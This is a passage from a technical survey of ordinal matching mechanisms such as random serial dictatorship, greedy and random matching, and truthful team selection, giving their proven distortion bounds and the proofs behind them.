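That left a wide gap between $n^{0.29}$ and $n$. Prasanna Ramakrishnan conjectured that the worst-case factor was $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ for some constant $\varepsilon > 0$, which would have made random serial dictatorship the first rule known to achieve a sublinear factor. In November 2026 Charikar and colleagues, including Ramakrishnan, disproved the conjecture with instances on which the factor is of order $n/\sqrt{\log n}$.

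On the line, one surplus agent has to remain after every step, and each step requires four times as many agents. The new construction spreads a larger surplus over many routes.

- The locations form a grid of levels and columns. The top location has $q$ agents and no items. The $q$ items they should get lie at distance 1 from it.
- Every other location has as many agents as items, so the optimum is $q$.
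- Each location has links to all locations in the next level that lie in later columns. A link into level $h$ has length $2^{h-1}$, so distances double with depth as they do on the line.

If no items are left at an agent's own location or at the locations above it on her routes, she takes a link down to the earliest column that still has items. The items near the top location are equally far away, but ties are broken against them.

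The proof gives each agent a random arrival time between 0 and 1 and sets a deadline for each column, by which its items should have run out. Once the earlier columns are empty, every displaced agent from the level above who has a link to column $j$ goes there. The construction sizes the groups so that the number of such agents arriving between the deadlines of columns $j-1$ and $j$ exceeds the number of column $j$'s own agents who have yet to arrive. The newcomers take the items that the late arrivals would have had, and the late arrivals move down to the next level. A location with too few agents might by chance not follow this pattern, so the construction leaves such locations out, which only slightly reduces the number of agents reaching the bottom.

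After the last deadline, on average at least two agents from the deepest level have yet to arrive and at most one item remains there. So on average at least one agent must travel at least $2^{D-1}$, where $D$ is the number of levels. Each extra level multiplies this distance by 2, the optimum $q$ by about 1.21 and the number of agents $n$ by about 1.65. Apart from a factor of $\sqrt D$ in the optimum, the ratio of the distance to the optimum therefore also grows by about 1.65 per level, in proportion to $n$. The $\sqrt D$ factor produces the $\sqrt{\log n}$.

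The researchers obtained the construction from GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, which they had asked to strengthen the earlier bound.

When cost is distance, the worst-case ratio of random serial dictatorship is now known up to a factor of order $\sqrt{\log n}$. The theorem is for large $n$ and leaves the constant unspecified, so it is of little use for a market of 64 agents, where an instance on the line already has a ratio of 8.1. The high ratios also depend on the optimal total distance being very small. In the 64-agent instance, 63 agents could stay where they are, and random serial dictatorship moves only a few of them.

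### Every truthful rule pays something

Until 2026, the only general limit on how well truthful rules could do was a lower bound of order $\log n$, which applies to all ordinal rules. Charikar and colleagues then proved the first lower bound that uses truthfulness. They showed that every ordinal rule that is truthful in expectation has a factor of at least $2^{c\sqrt{\log n}}$ for some constant $c > 0$. This grows faster than any power of $\log n$ but more slowly than any positive power of $n$.

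When costs are distances, an ordinal rule is truthful in expectation exactly when it meets the stricter condition that no agent can raise her chance of getting one of her $k$ favourites, for any $k$, by misreporting.

The instance is again a line with growing groups. For each $t$ from 0 to $k$, group $t$ has $r^t$ agents and $r^t$ items at position $2^t$, except that the single item of group 0 is at 0. The optimal cost is 1. Agents outside the last group rank the next group's items above the item at 0. Suppose a truthful rule has factor $F$. Randomly permuting the agents' names makes the rule anonymous, keeps it truthful and does not raise $F$.

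1. Somebody has to take the item at 0. Agents in the last group are $2^k$ away from it, so the chance that one of them takes it is at most $F/2^k$. Otherwise the expected cost would exceed $F$.
2. Let an agent in an earlier group $t$ submit the ranking of group $t+1$. Now $r^{t+1}+1$ agents with identical rankings want the $r^{t+1}$ items at $2^{t+1}$, and each has the same probability $p$ of missing out.
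3. The rankings would be the same if she really lived at $2^{t+1}$. The optimum would then be $2^t+1$, and every agent who missed out would travel at least $2^t$. Because the rule has factor $F$, this means $p\,(r^{t+1}+1)\,2^t \le F(2^t+1)$, so $p$ is at most $2F/(r^{t+1}+1)$.
4. By impersonating the next group, she gets one of its items with probability at least $1-p$. To be truthful, the rule must give her at least that chance of an item she likes as much as those or better when she is honest. Her honest chance of getting the item at 0 is therefore at most $p$.
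5. Adding up over the $r^t$ agents in group $t$, the chance that one of them takes the item at 0 is less than $2F/r$. All the chances together must equal 1, so

$$1 \;\le\; F\left(\frac{1}{2^k} + \frac{2k}{r}\right).$$

With $r = k2^{k+1}$, the factor $F$ is at least $2^{k-1}$. The number of agents is about $r^k$, and its logarithm is of order $k^2$, which gives the theorem.

A rule that keeps the cost low must almost always leave a large group in place, which makes it easy for one outsider to join the group by misreporting. The same proof works for envy-free rules, since an agent who would gain by impersonating the next group would also envy it. With $k = 3$, the proof needs 112,945 agents to establish a factor of only 4.

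### Deterministic truthful rules

The lower bound is much stronger for rules without a lottery. Charikar and colleagues prove that every deterministic rule that is truthful and Pareto optimal has a factor of at least $2^n-1$, so none has a better worst-case factor than serial dictatorship with a fixed order.

The proof is easiest to follow with three agents. A is at 1, B at 2 and C at 4, and the items are at 0, 2 and 4. A ranks the items 2, 0, 4; B ranks them 2, 4, 0; and C ranks them 4, 2, 0. Averaging any rule that is truthful in expectation and always Pareto optimal over the six ways of assigning the agents' names to the three positions gives an anonymous rule that keeps both properties.

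The proof uses the fact that, under a truthful mechanism, an agent who changes her ranking but keeps the same set of top $k$ items cannot change her chance of getting one of them. Otherwise, she could gain by reporting one ranking when the other is true.

- **A gets the item at 0 with probability 1/2.** Suppose A submits B's ranking. Pareto optimality gives the item at 2 to A or B, because if C had it, she and whoever held the item at 4 would swap. A and B have the same ranking, so A gets the item at 2 with probability 1/2. It is also her honest first choice, so her chance of it is 1/2 when she is honest. She never gets the item at 4, because C would gladly swap for it, and so she gets the item at 0 the other half of the time.
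- **B gets it with probability 1/3.** Suppose first that all three submit C's ranking. Each gets the item at 0 with probability 1/3. If A now switches to B's ranking, her top two items are the same set, so that 1/3 stays the same. She never gets the item at 4, because she would swap it for the item at 2, and so she gets the item at 2 with probability 2/3. That chance stays the same when she switches to her own ranking, which leaves 1/3 for the item at 0. B and C, with identical rankings, share the remaining 2/3 equally. Finally B returns to her own ranking, which has the same top two items as C's, and her chance of the item at 0 remains 1/3.
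- **C gets it with the remaining probability, 1/6.**

The original rule is deterministic, so an average probability of 1/6 over the six namings means that C gets the item at 0 in exactly one of them. In that naming C travels 4 and the other two agents together travel at least 3, so the total is at least 7, while the optimum is 1. For $n$ agents, the same reasoning shows by induction that the last agent gets the item at 0 with probability $1/n!$, as under the random order.

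The theorem does not assume that the rule is neutral or nonbossy, so it covers top trading cycles, the inheritance and brokerage rules, and bossy rules, as long as they are truthful and Pareto optimal. It also holds when the designer knows where the items are, because the proof keeps the items fixed and changes only the agents' rankings.

Some truthful rules are not Pareto optimal. One well-known family gives each item an artificial ranking of the agents and runs deferred acceptance, in which agents apply to items in order of preference and each item provisionally keeps the applicant it ranks highest. Many school systems use these rules. Anari, Charikar and Ramakrishnan (2023), in *Distortion in metric matching with ordinal preferences*, showed that a large class of such rules also has a factor of at least $2^n-1$.

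Charikar and colleagues conjecture that every randomized rule that is truthful in expectation and always produces a Pareto optimal assignment has a factor of order $n$, up to logarithmic terms. That would make random serial dictatorship nearly the best of these rules. None of them beats it for up to four agents and as many items, because averaging such a rule over the agents' names doesn't raise its factor, and the uniqueness results described earlier mean that the average is random serial dictatorship. A proof for large markets would have to include a version of the branching result, so Charikar and colleagues expect it to be hard.

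Caragiannis and colleagues prove that with only two locations, serial dictatorship has a factor of 3 and no truthful rule does better, even if it uses a lottery and the agents' exact positions. A random order doesn't help, since each location can hold many items. Suppose one agent is at 1, one item is at 0, and 100 agents and 100 items are at 2. If the agent at 1 breaks its tie in favor of 2, the expected cost with a random order is about 2.98, while the optimal cost is 1.

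### Rules that need not be truthful

Anari and colleagues showed that a deterministic ordinal rule can avoid the exponential loss if it does not have to be truthful. Their procedure, RepMatch, sorts the agents into clusters, each with a representative.

1. At first every agent is a cluster of her own and represents herself.
2. Take two clusters and look at each representative's favourite items, as many as her cluster has members. If the two lists share an item, merge the clusters and keep one of the representatives.
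3. When no lists overlap, give each cluster its representative's favourites, in any way.

If two representatives both have an item near the top of their lists, they must be fairly close together, so a merged cluster does not spread too far. The rule for choosing the representative depends on how many times a cluster has merged with one of equal standing, which can happen at most $\log_2 n$ times. Only those merges double the bound on the distance from a member to her representative, so the total cost is at most $2n^2$ times the optimum.

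In the four-agent example, the agents at 1 and 2 both want the item at 2, so they merge into a cluster. If the agent at 1 represents them, her two favourite items are those at 2 and 0, nobody else is affected, and the total is 1 or 3. If the agent at 2 represents them, her second favourite is the item at 4, so the agent at 4 joins the cluster and the total can reach 7. Both cases give a lower total than the fixed order's 15.

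Lotteries can also yield better deterministic rules. Haqi and Oveis Gharan (2026), in *On Thin Perfect Matchings up to Polylogarithmic Factors*, prove that a designer can turn any randomised rule with factor $F$ into a deterministic one with a factor of order $F\log^2 n\,\log\log n$. The deterministic rule uses the lottery's pairing probabilities to choose an assignment. For any split of the agents and items into two groups, this assignment has not many more pairs between the groups than the lottery has on average, so if the lottery rarely matches agents to items across a gap, the assignment rarely does either. Applied to random serial dictatorship, this gives a deterministic rule with a nearly linear factor. By the theorem on deterministic rules, it cannot be both truthful and Pareto optimal. Charikar and colleagues have since found a randomised rule with a factor of order $n^{0.79}$, whereas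 the probabilistic serial rule can have an exponential factor.

No ordinal rule can bring the factor below order $\log n$. Anari and colleagues place the agents at the ends of a branching tree and the items at the forks. Every branch has one more agent than it has items, so any assignment must send at least one agent out of every branch. Many different sets of distances fit the same rankings, and whatever the rule does, some of them make one departure long at each of the $\log_2 n$ levels, while in the best assignment only one agent is a nonzero distance from their item.

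The best possible factor on a line is 3, and a deterministic rule can achieve it from rankings alone, according to a 2025 paper by Filos-Ratsikas, Gkatzelis and others cited in *Metric Facility Assignment with Partial Information* (Gkatzelis, Karimi and colleagues, 2026). If the order of the agents and items along the line is known, matching them from left to right is optimal. In the four-agent example, this moves only the agent at 1, who goes to the item at 0. On the same line, serial dictatorship loses a factor of $2^n-1$ with a fixed order and at least about $n^{0.29}$ with a random order. Most of the loss on a line therefore comes from serial dictatorship itself, not from the missing distances.

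If the designer knows the distances between the items, as is realistic for schools or car parks with public addresses, the total distance can be kept within three times the optimum in any metric, as Elliot Anshelevich and Wennan Zhu showed in 2021. The designer treats each agent as if she lived at her favourite item and computes the best assignment for those positions. An agent's true distance to her favourite is at most her distance to the item she gets in the true optimum, so applying the triangle inequality twice gives the bound. In the example, the agents at 1 and 2 are both treated as living at 2, and one of them must get the item at 0. If the agent at 2 gets it, the total is 3 and the optimum is 1, so the bound is reached.

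Online matching has a similar gap between greedy choice and planning. Against the worst arrival order, the greedy algorithm's factor is $2^n-1$, and *Optimal analysis of Greedy for stochastic online Euclidean matching* (2026) cites a factor of $2n-1$ for better deterministic algorithms. Under random arrivals, it cites a factor of order $\log n$, compared with nearly $n$ for greedy. The better algorithms use the actual distances, however, and Caragiannis and colleagues point out that they do not translate into truthful rules.

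Gkatzelis and colleagues studied how much a little more information helps. Suppose each agent marks every item that is at most $1+\sqrt2$ times as far away as her nearest one. With these marks and the distances between items, but no rankings, a designer can achieve a factor of $1+\sqrt2$, or about 2.41, in any metric. On a line, adding the rankings reduces the factor to 2. Neither the marks nor the distances between items guarantee a finite factor on their own.

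## Combining the rule with greedy and random matching

Random serial dictatorship can be worse than the optimum by a factor of nearly $n$ when the goal is to minimise distance, but it stays within a small constant factor of the optimum when the goal is to maximise distance. This is because, by the triangle inequality, a large distance in the best matching guarantees many other large distances, and a rule's matching can include some of those instead.

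### Why a random matching already does well

Suppose that $n$ agents must form pairs and that $w(x,y)$ is the distance between $x$ and $y$. If the best matching pairs $x$ with $y$, then for every agent $z$

$$w(x,y) \le w(x,z) + w(z,y).$$

Summing this over all $n$ choices of $z$ and all pairs in the best matching gives $n \cdot \mathrm{OPT}$ on the left. On the right, each distance between two agents appears twice, so the sum is $2W$, where $W$ is the total of all the distances. A random matching contains any given pair with probability $1/(n-1)$, so its expected total is $W/(n-1)$, which is more than half the optimum. The factor of 2 is tight. If half the agents are at one point and half at another, the best matching pairs every agent with one at the other point, while a random matching does this for only about half of its pairs.

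Matching agents to items costs more, because the detour from agent $x$ to item $y$ has to pass through another item $b$ and another agent $a$:

$$w(x,y) \le w(x,b) + w(a,b) + w(a,y).$$

*Tradeoffs Between Information and Ordinal Approximation for Bipartite Matching* (Anshelevich and Zhu, 2017) shows that averaging over all $a$ and $b$ gives three terms instead of two, and a factor of 3. The ratio approaches 3 as $n$ grows if each agent is at distance 3 from one item, a different item for each agent, and at distance 1 from all the others. The optimum is then $3n$, and the expected value of a random matching is $n+2$.

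### When only the agents have preferences

In that last example, each agent's favourite is her own item, so the rankings are enough for serial dictatorship to find the optimum. In other markets, serial dictatorship with a fixed order can still be as bad as random matching. For example, if agents are at 0 and 1 on a line, items are at 0 and just beyond 2, and the agent at 1 chooses first, she takes the item beyond 2, which is very slightly farther from her than the item at 0. The other agent is left with the item at her own position, so the total distance is about 1. Swapping the items would give about 3.

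No market is worse than this. Let agent $x$ take item $y$ at her turn. In the best matching of those who remain, $x$ would have had some item $b$, and some agent $a$ would have had $y$. Now $a$ can have $b$ instead, so the optimum falls by at most

$$w(x,b) + w(a,y) - w(a,b) \;\le\; 2w(x,b) + w(x,y) \;\le\; 3w(x,y).$$

The first step follows from the detour inequality, and the second holds because $x$ preferred $y$ to $b$. So each turn destroys at most three times what it collects. Anshelevich and Zhu credit this bound to Kalyanasundaram and Pruhs's work on online matching.

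A random order lowers the factor to at most $1+\sqrt2$, or about 2.41. The proof compares the average loss with the average gain in a turn with $m$ agents waiting, where the gain is the distance from the chosen agent to her favourite remaining item.

1. The term $w(x,b)$ averages $\mathrm{OPT}/m$. Nobody does better in the optimum than with her favourite, so this is at most the average gain.
2. For the rest of the loss, $w(a,y) - w(a,b)$, take the matching with the smallest possible total, MIN, and let $c$ be the agent who gets $b$ in it. A detour through $c$ shows that the difference is at most $w(c,b) + w(c,y)$. As $x$ varies, each agent plays the part of $c$ once, so this averages at most $\mathrm{MIN}/m$ plus one more average gain.
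3. If MIN is at least $\mathrm{OPT}/(1+\sqrt2)$, every possible outcome is good enough and the proof is finished. Otherwise $\mathrm{MIN}/m$ is less than $\sqrt2-1$ times the average gain, and the total loss is at most $2 + (\sqrt2-1) = 1+\sqrt2$ times the gain.

The third step is needed because a single turn can lower the optimum by nearly three times the value it adds, even on average. Suppose agent 1 is at distance 3 from item 1, all other distances are 1, and everyone breaks ties in favour of item 1. Whoever chooses first takes item 1, which adds about 1 on average and lowers the optimum by 3. A loss this large cannot recur, because every matching in this market has value at least $n$ and the best has value only $n+2$.

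Top trading cycles with fixed initial owners cannot achieve a factor below 3 either. Assigning the items to initial owners at random gives the same lottery as random serial dictatorship, so it also lowers the factor to $1+\sqrt2$.

If each agent ranks only her top share $\alpha$ of the items, the designer can let that share of the agents choose in random order and assign the rest at random. Anshelevich and Zhu prove a factor of $3-(2-\sqrt2)\alpha$, which is about 2.71 when agents rank half the items. They also drop the triangle inequality and assume only that the largest value is at most $\beta$ times the smallest. The factor is then $\sqrt{\beta-3/4}+1/2$, which equals 2 when $\beta=3$.

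Additional kinds of information improve the approximation factor more than longer preference lists do. If both sides submit rankings, as job applicants and employers might, a mixture of greedy and random steps achieves a factor of 1.8. If the designer knows the order of all the distances but not their sizes, the factor falls to 1.25. Anshelevich and Zhu leave open whether truthful rules can do as well with this extra information.

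### Three building blocks when agents rank each other

When pupils, colleagues or tennis players are paired with each other, everyone ranks everyone else. An agent's value for a partner is the distance between them, so both partners get the same value. For this setting, *An Ordinal Approach to Approximation Algorithms* (Anshelevich and Sekar, 2018) combines greedy matching, random matching and random serial dictatorship. Under serial dictatorship, the agent whose turn it is picks a partner instead of an item. To find a greedy pair from the rankings alone, the designer starts with any agent, goes to her favourite available partner, then to that partner's favourite, and so on. The distance never shrinks from one step to the next, so with strict preferences the search ends at two agents who are each other's favourite available partner.

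Each of the three has an approximation factor of 2 when everyone must have a partner. For greedy matching, we can compare each pair in the best matching with the first greedy pair that includes either of its members. Both members were still available when that greedy pair was chosen, and the member who is in both pairs preferred her greedy partner, so the greedy pair is at least as far apart. Each greedy pair is compared with at most two pairs of the best matching, which gives the factor of 2.

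Serial dictatorship with a fixed order achieves only a 3-approximation. If one agent is at 0, one just beyond 1 and two at −1, and the agent at 0 chooses first, she takes the agent just beyond 1 and leaves the two at −1 with each other. The total distance is about 1, while the best possible is about 3.

Random matching ignores agents' reports, and serial dictatorship uses an agent's ranking only if the designer draws her, so both rules are truthful no matter how many pairs the designer wants to match.

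Greedy matching is truthful only when everyone ends up with a partner. In each pair that forms before an agent is matched, both members prefer each other to everyone still available, and she cannot separate them by changing her report. The partner she gets by reporting honestly is her favourite among the agents who remain, so no lie gets her a better one.

The argument breaks down if the designer stops early. Suppose the designer wants only one pair, and an agent knows that two others rank each other first. If a fourth agent ranks her first, she can falsely report that she ranks that agent first too. Both pairs are then eligible, and if the tie-breaking rule favours hers, she gets a partner when a truthful report would have left her unmatched.

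A more elaborate lie appears in Anshelevich and Sekar's example with six agents, where the designer wants a diverse team of four and each member values the sum of her distances to her three teammates. The designer forms two greedy pairs and makes their members the team. The relevant parts of the rankings are:

| Agent | Ranks highest |
|---|---|
| a | b, then c, then d |
| b | a, then d |
| c | a, then e |
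| d | b, then e |
| e | f |
| f | e |

Ties go first to pairs that include a or b, then to pairs with e or f. With honest reports, a and b rank each other first and form the first pair, e and f form the second, and the team is a, b, e, f. If a instead names c as her favourite, a and c form the first pair. Of those left, b and d rank each other first, and their pair wins the tie against e and f. The team is then a and her three favourites, b, c and d. If her distances are 2 to b, 1.9 to c, 1.6 to d and 1 to each of e and f, the lie raises her value from 4 to 5.5. Passing over b did not hurt her because b joined the team anyway.

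Serial dictatorship has the same weakness when it selects a team, because an agent whose favourite is likely to be chosen without her help does better by naming someone else.

### A lottery over greedy and random matching

Greedy matching and random matching do badly on different markets. When agents are split equally between two points, greedy matching reaches the optimum and random matching gets half of it. Greedy matching does badly when a quarter of the agents are at one point, a quarter at a second and half at a third, with the points equally far apart except that the first two are very slightly farther from each other. The best matching pairs everyone at the third point with someone at the first or second. Greedy matching instead pairs the agents at the first point with those at the second, which leaves those at the third to pair among themselves at distance zero.

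| Rule, in a large market of this kind | Share of the best total |
|---|---|
| Greedy matching | 1/2 |
| Random matching | 5/8 |
| Greedy with probability 3/7, random with 4/7 | 4/7 |
| Random serial dictatorship, if the third group's choices are spread evenly | 3/4 |

Anshelevich and Sekar prove in *Truthful Mechanisms for Matching and Clustering in an Ordinal World* (2016) that the lottery in the third row is always within a factor of 1.7638 of the optimum. The lottery is universally truthful because both parts are truthful when everyone is paired and the draw does not depend on the reports.

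The proof splits the greedy pairs into two halves by distance. $T$ is the set of agents in the half with the largest distances, and $B$ is the set of agents in the other half. The pairs in $B$ are worth a share $x$ of the optimum.

1. The earlier argument let each greedy pair stand in for at most two optimal pairs. There are as many greedy pairs as optimal ones, so the larger half of the greedy pairs, counted twice, already covers the whole optimum. The pairs in $T$ are therefore worth at least half of it, and greedy matching achieves at least $1/2 + x$.
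2. If $x$ is small, the agents in $B$ must be close together, because each greedy pair is at least as far apart as its members are from anyone who pairs later. Adding up these comparisons shows that the sum of all distances within $B$, written $w(B)$, is at most $xn \cdot \mathrm{OPT}$.
3. The optimum then has to get its value from distances between $T$ and $B$, which a random matching picks up about half the time. Applying the detour inequality to detours through $B$ gives

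$$\mathrm{E}[\text{random}] \;\ge\; \tfrac12\,\mathrm{OPT} + \frac{w(T) - w(B)}{n}.$$

4. The pairs in $T$ are worth at least half the optimum, and the averaging argument within $T$ turns this into $w(T)/n \ge \mathrm{OPT}/8$. Random matching therefore achieves at least $5/8 - x$.

A more careful count in the second step uses the fact that later pairs have fewer agents left to compare with. It improves the bound to $5/8 - x + 2x^2$ when $x \le 1/8$. The lottery's expected share of the optimum is then at least

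$$\tfrac37\left(\tfrac12+x\right)+\tfrac47\left(\tfrac58-x+2x^2\right) = \tfrac47 - \tfrac{x}{7} + \tfrac{8x^2}{7}.$$

This is smallest at $x = 1/16$, where it equals 127/224, and the inverse is 1.7638.

For $x$ above 1/8, the proof has only $\tfrac32x^2$ in place of $2x^2$, and the smallest value in that range is again 127/224, at $x = 1/8$. The lottery's odd probabilities balance the two minima, since choosing random matching more often would lower the guarantee at $x = 1/8$ and choosing it less often would lower it near $x = 1/16$. The three-point market corresponds to $x = 0$ and gives a ratio of 7/4, so the analysis of this lottery is nearly tight, and a truthful rule with a factor below 7/4 would have to be a different one.

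Random serial dictatorship easily beats the lottery in the three-point market, but its proven factor is 2. A designer who wants the best guarantee would therefore choose the lottery, even though it ignores everyone's reports more than half the time.

### How far rankings go without truthfulness

A designer who assumes that agents report truthfully can get a slightly better guarantee. *Blind, Greedy, and Random* (Anshelevich and Sekar, 2015) introduced an algorithm with an approximation factor of 1.6.

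1. Run greedy matching until two-thirds of the agents have partners.
2. Toss a coin. On heads, pair the remaining third of the agents with one another at random.
3. On tails, break up half of the greedy pairs at random, and pair the agents this releases with the remaining third at random.

The greedy pairs from the first step are already worth at least half the optimum. Two-thirds of a complete greedy matching is enough to guarantee this, whichever pairs come first. The most valuable half would also be enough, but we cannot tell from rankings which pairs those are, and greedy matching may not find them first.

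Let $R$ be the expected value of the random pairs on heads, when the remaining agents pair with one another. The matching on heads is then worth at least $\tfrac12\mathrm{OPT} + R$. If $R$ is small, the remaining agents are close together, and the optimal matching must get its value by pairing some of them with agents in the greedy pairs. On tails, the random pairs are worth at least $\tfrac12\mathrm{OPT} - R$, and the surviving greedy pairs add $\tfrac14\mathrm{OPT}$. The average of the two outcomes is at least $\tfrac58\mathrm{OPT}$, whatever $R$ is. The algorithm is not truthful, because it stops the greedy stage early and what happens to an agent next depends on whether she already has a partner.

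No ordinal rule can have a factor below 1.25, and no deterministic one a factor below 1.5. Anshelevich and Sekar prove this with four agents whose rankings are

- a: b, c, d
- b: a, d, c
- c: a, b, d
- d: b, a, c.

Two sets of distances fit these rankings. In the first, c and d are almost at the same point and all other distances are 1. In the second, a and b are at distance 2 and all other distances are 1. Pairing a with b and c with d gives a total distance of 1 in the first case and 3 in the second, while pairing a with c and b with d gives 2 in both. The optimum is 2 in the first case and 3 in the second. The best deterministic rule pairs a with c and b with d, which can fall short of the optimum by a factor of 1.5. The best lottery pairs a with b and c with d with probability 2/5, and otherwise pairs a with c and b with d. Its expected total is 1.6 out of 2 in the first case and 2.4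 out of 3 in the second, a factor of 1.25 in both.

### Choosing exactly k pairs

Sometimes a designer wants only a certain number of pairs, such as ten pairs of speakers from a large club. Choosing them at random can give a very bad result. If 99 of 100 agents are at one point and the last is far away, a single random pair includes her with probability only 2%. The approximation factor of random matching is proportional to $n/k$. Greedy matching keeps its factor of 2 but is no longer truthful.

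Random serial dictatorship, stopped after $k$ pairs, is truthful and has a factor of 2. Suppose the designer draws agent $a$, who takes $s$. If $a$'s partner in the best set of pairs is $o$ and $s$'s partner is $t$, then $o$ and $t$ can now pair up. By the triangle inequality, the optimum for the remaining pairs falls by at most

$$w(a,o) + w(s,t) - w(o,t) \;\le\; w(a,o) + w(o,s).$$

The first term is at most the distance from $a$ to her favourite, and the second is at most the distance from $o$ to hers. The designer was equally likely to draw $a$ or $o$, so on average the loss is at most twice the gain. If $a$ has no partner in the best set, the loss from dropping one pair from that set is at most $2w(a,s)$, and the same bound holds.

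In this case, requiring truthfulness does not worsen the approximation factor, because no ordinal rule has a better factor for every $k$. Suppose the agents form $m$ couples and each agent ranks their partner first. One couple, chosen at random, is at distance 2, and all other distances are 1. The rankings don't depend on which couple is chosen, so if a rule must pick one pair, the expected distance of that pair is at most $1 + 1/m$, while the optimum is 2.

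### Building a tour

The next problem is to seat everyone around a round table so that the sum of the distances between neighbours is as large as possible, which computer scientists call the maximum travelling salesman problem. Each agent values the sum of her distances to her two neighbours. Anshelevich and Sekar solve it with a version of serial dictatorship:

1. Draw two agents at random and seat them side by side. One of them will make no choices.
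2. The other chooses her favourite among the unseated agents as her second neighbour.
3. The newcomer chooses the next agent in the same way, and so on until everyone is seated. The last agent closes the circle.

Each agent chooses when one of her neighbours is already fixed, so she can do no better than to name her favourite for the remaining place. This is why the first pair has to be random. Suppose agent a could choose her own first neighbour from b, c and d, whom she ranks in that order, and suppose b prefers c to d while c prefers d to b. If she names b, the circle is a, b, c, d, and she sits between b and d. If she names c, the circle is a, c, d, b, and she sits between her two favourites. She therefore gains by lying, as an agent can when two people take turns picking items.

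The approximation factor is 2. If two agents are neighbours in the best seating and both make choices, whichever chose first could have chosen the other, so the neighbour she chose is at least as far from her. Each choice accounts for at most two links of the best seating in this way. The last agent to be seated makes no choice, so her two links need a separate argument, which uses the triangle inequality and the fact that she was available to everyone throughout.

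When truthfulness is not required, Anshelevich and Sekar reduce the approximation factor to 32/17, or about 1.88, in large groups by combining greedy and random pieces of tours. Their first algorithm for the problem achieved 2.14.

### Choosing a team: 6 or 8?

Selecting a diverse team of $k$ members is harder. The aim is to maximise the sum of all the distances within the team, a problem known as densest $k$-subgraph. Greedy matching and serial dictatorship both tempt agents to name someone other than their favourite, as the six-agent example showed, and a random team may miss the few agents who matter. Anshelevich and Sekar's solution is to listen only to agents who are about to be excluded. In each round, the designer does the following:

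1. Draw two of the available agents at random, an adviser a and a second agent x.
2. Find b, the adviser's favourite among the other available agents.
3. With probability 1/2, put a and x on the team. Otherwise put b and x on the team and exclude the adviser for good.

The adviser's ranking affects the outcome only if she is excluded, so lying can never help her.

The 2016 paper gives this algorithm a factor of 6, while the 2018 version gives 8 for the same steps without commenting on the change. The two proofs treat excluded advisers differently. The algorithm looks for b among the agents who are still available, but the 2016 proof takes b to be the adviser's favourite among everyone not yet on the team, including advisers excluded in earlier rounds. It then uses the distance between a and b as an upper limit on a's distance to anyone outside the team. This limit can fail if, for example,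 everyone is at one point except for one distant agent, who is excluded as an adviser in the first round. In later rounds the distance between a and b is zero, although both are far from the excluded agent, who may belong to the best team.

The 2018 proof avoids this problem by working with the pool of available agents. In each round, it compares what the algorithm adds with how much the best team in the current pool shrinks, with a separate argument for the case in which a, b and x all belong to that team. The loss is at most 8 times the gain in every round, so the factor of 8 is proved, but the factor of 6 has no valid proof. The algorithm may still never do worse than 6. The distant agent breaks a step in the proof of that factor, but the algorithm handles her fairly well because nearly every adviser names her.

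If truthfulness is not required, taking the members of $k/2$ greedy pairs as the team gives a factor of 4. By the averaging argument, the distances within this team add up to at least $k/2$ times the total value of the pairs. The distances within the best team add up to at most $k$ times the total value of the best $k/2$ pairs, and those pairs have at most twice the value of the greedy ones. With a larger team of $\beta k$ members, for $\beta$ up to 2, the factor relative to the best team of $k$ is $4/\beta^2$, so about 1.4 times as many members are enough for a factor of 2.

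No ordinal rule can guarantee a factor below 2 for teams of every size. Even when the distances are known, finding the best team is NP-hard, and the best efficient methods that Anshelevich and Sekar cite also have a factor of 2.

### The price of truthfulness

The table lists the best of these guarantees. It also covers splitting agents into groups of equal size, such as wedding guests at tables, to maximise the distances within groups. Random grouping has a factor of 2 for this problem, by the same averaging argument as for pairs.

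| Task | Truthful and ordinal | Ordinal only | Proven limit for ordinal rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair everyone | 1.7638 | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| Choose exactly $k$ pairs | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Split into equal groups | 2 | 2 | none given |
| Seat everyone in a circle | 2 | 1.88 | none given |
| Choose a team of $k$ | 8 | 4 | 2 |

When everyone must be paired, requiring truthfulness seems to weaken the guarantee only slightly. The truthful lottery guarantees 56.7% of the optimum (a factor of 1.7638), and the algorithm that relies on honest reports guarantees 62.5% (a factor of 1.6). The gap is large only for the team problem. No later work seems to have improved on either factor, or on the factor of $1+\sqrt2$ for agents choosing items.

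The gaps in the table may also be artefacts of the proofs. Anshelevich and Sekar describe them as a clear separation between the two kinds of rule, but acknowledge that they have no matching lower bounds, so better truthful rules might close some of the gaps. When distance is a cost, Charikar and colleagues did prove a lower bound specific to truthful rules that grows with the size of the market. Anari and colleagues list maximum matching, unlike the minimum-cost version, among the problems for which constant-factor approximations are possible.

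### How much depends on the triangle inequality

Distances are a natural model for diversity, where people are points in a space of skills or beliefs, but a less obvious one for friendship. Anshelevich and Sekar justify the assumption with a version of the idea that a friend of a friend is a friend. If, in every triangle, each tie is at least a third as strong as the other two combined, the triangle inequality follows. This is a strong requirement, since two people who each have a tie of strength 0.9 to a third person must have a tie of at least 0.6 to each other. A school whose pupils form separate cliques with no ties between them violates both this requirement and the triangle inequality.

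Random matching, greedy matching and serial dictatorship differ in how much they need the assumption. If the agents form couples who value each other at 1 and everyone else at almost nothing, random matching pairs each couple with probability only $1/(n-1)$, whereas greedy matching and serial dictatorship pair them all. Serial dictatorship fails when two agents, y and z, value each other at 1 and everyone else ranks z first but gets almost nothing from her. Unless y or z chooses first, somebody else takes z and nearly all the value is lost, so the expected total is about $2/n$ of the optimum.

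Greedy matching finds the best pair in both cases. The proof that it achieves at least half the optimum compares only pairs that share a member, using that member's ranking, so it does not need the triangle inequality. The designer uses greedy matching with probability 3/7, so the lottery yields at least 3/14 of the optimum in expectation, a factor of about 4.7, even when the values are not distances.

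In *Utilitarians Without Utilities*, Abramowitz and Anshelevich extend greedy choice to networks in which agents may have several links, without assuming the triangle inequality. At each step the designer adds a link that both of its agents prefer to any other link still allowed. If no agent may have more than $b$ links, the approximation factor is at most $b+1$ for a broad class of constraints. The factor is 2 if the number of links per agent is the only constraint, and also for tours and for spanning trees, which connect everyone without forming a loop. It is 4 for networks that can be drawn on paper without crossing links.

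Knowing only the agents' rankings worsens the approximation only slightly in these problems. A designer who knew all the values and always added the most valuable link would reach the optimum for spanning trees and a factor of 3 for networks without crossings, but would still have a factor of 2 for tours. Truthfulness is harder to guarantee, because an agent with several links can again profit by naming a less preferred partner first and counting on her favourite to link with her later.

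## Stopping the random-order rule early and repairing the rest

A designer can combine serial dictatorship with other methods and keep the result truthful when distances represent values. When they represent costs, the best combination found so far is not truthful, but it is the first rule whose worst-case factor grows more slowly than $n$. It runs random serial dictatorship for most of the agents and uses another method for the rest.

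### Most of the cost falls on the last choosers

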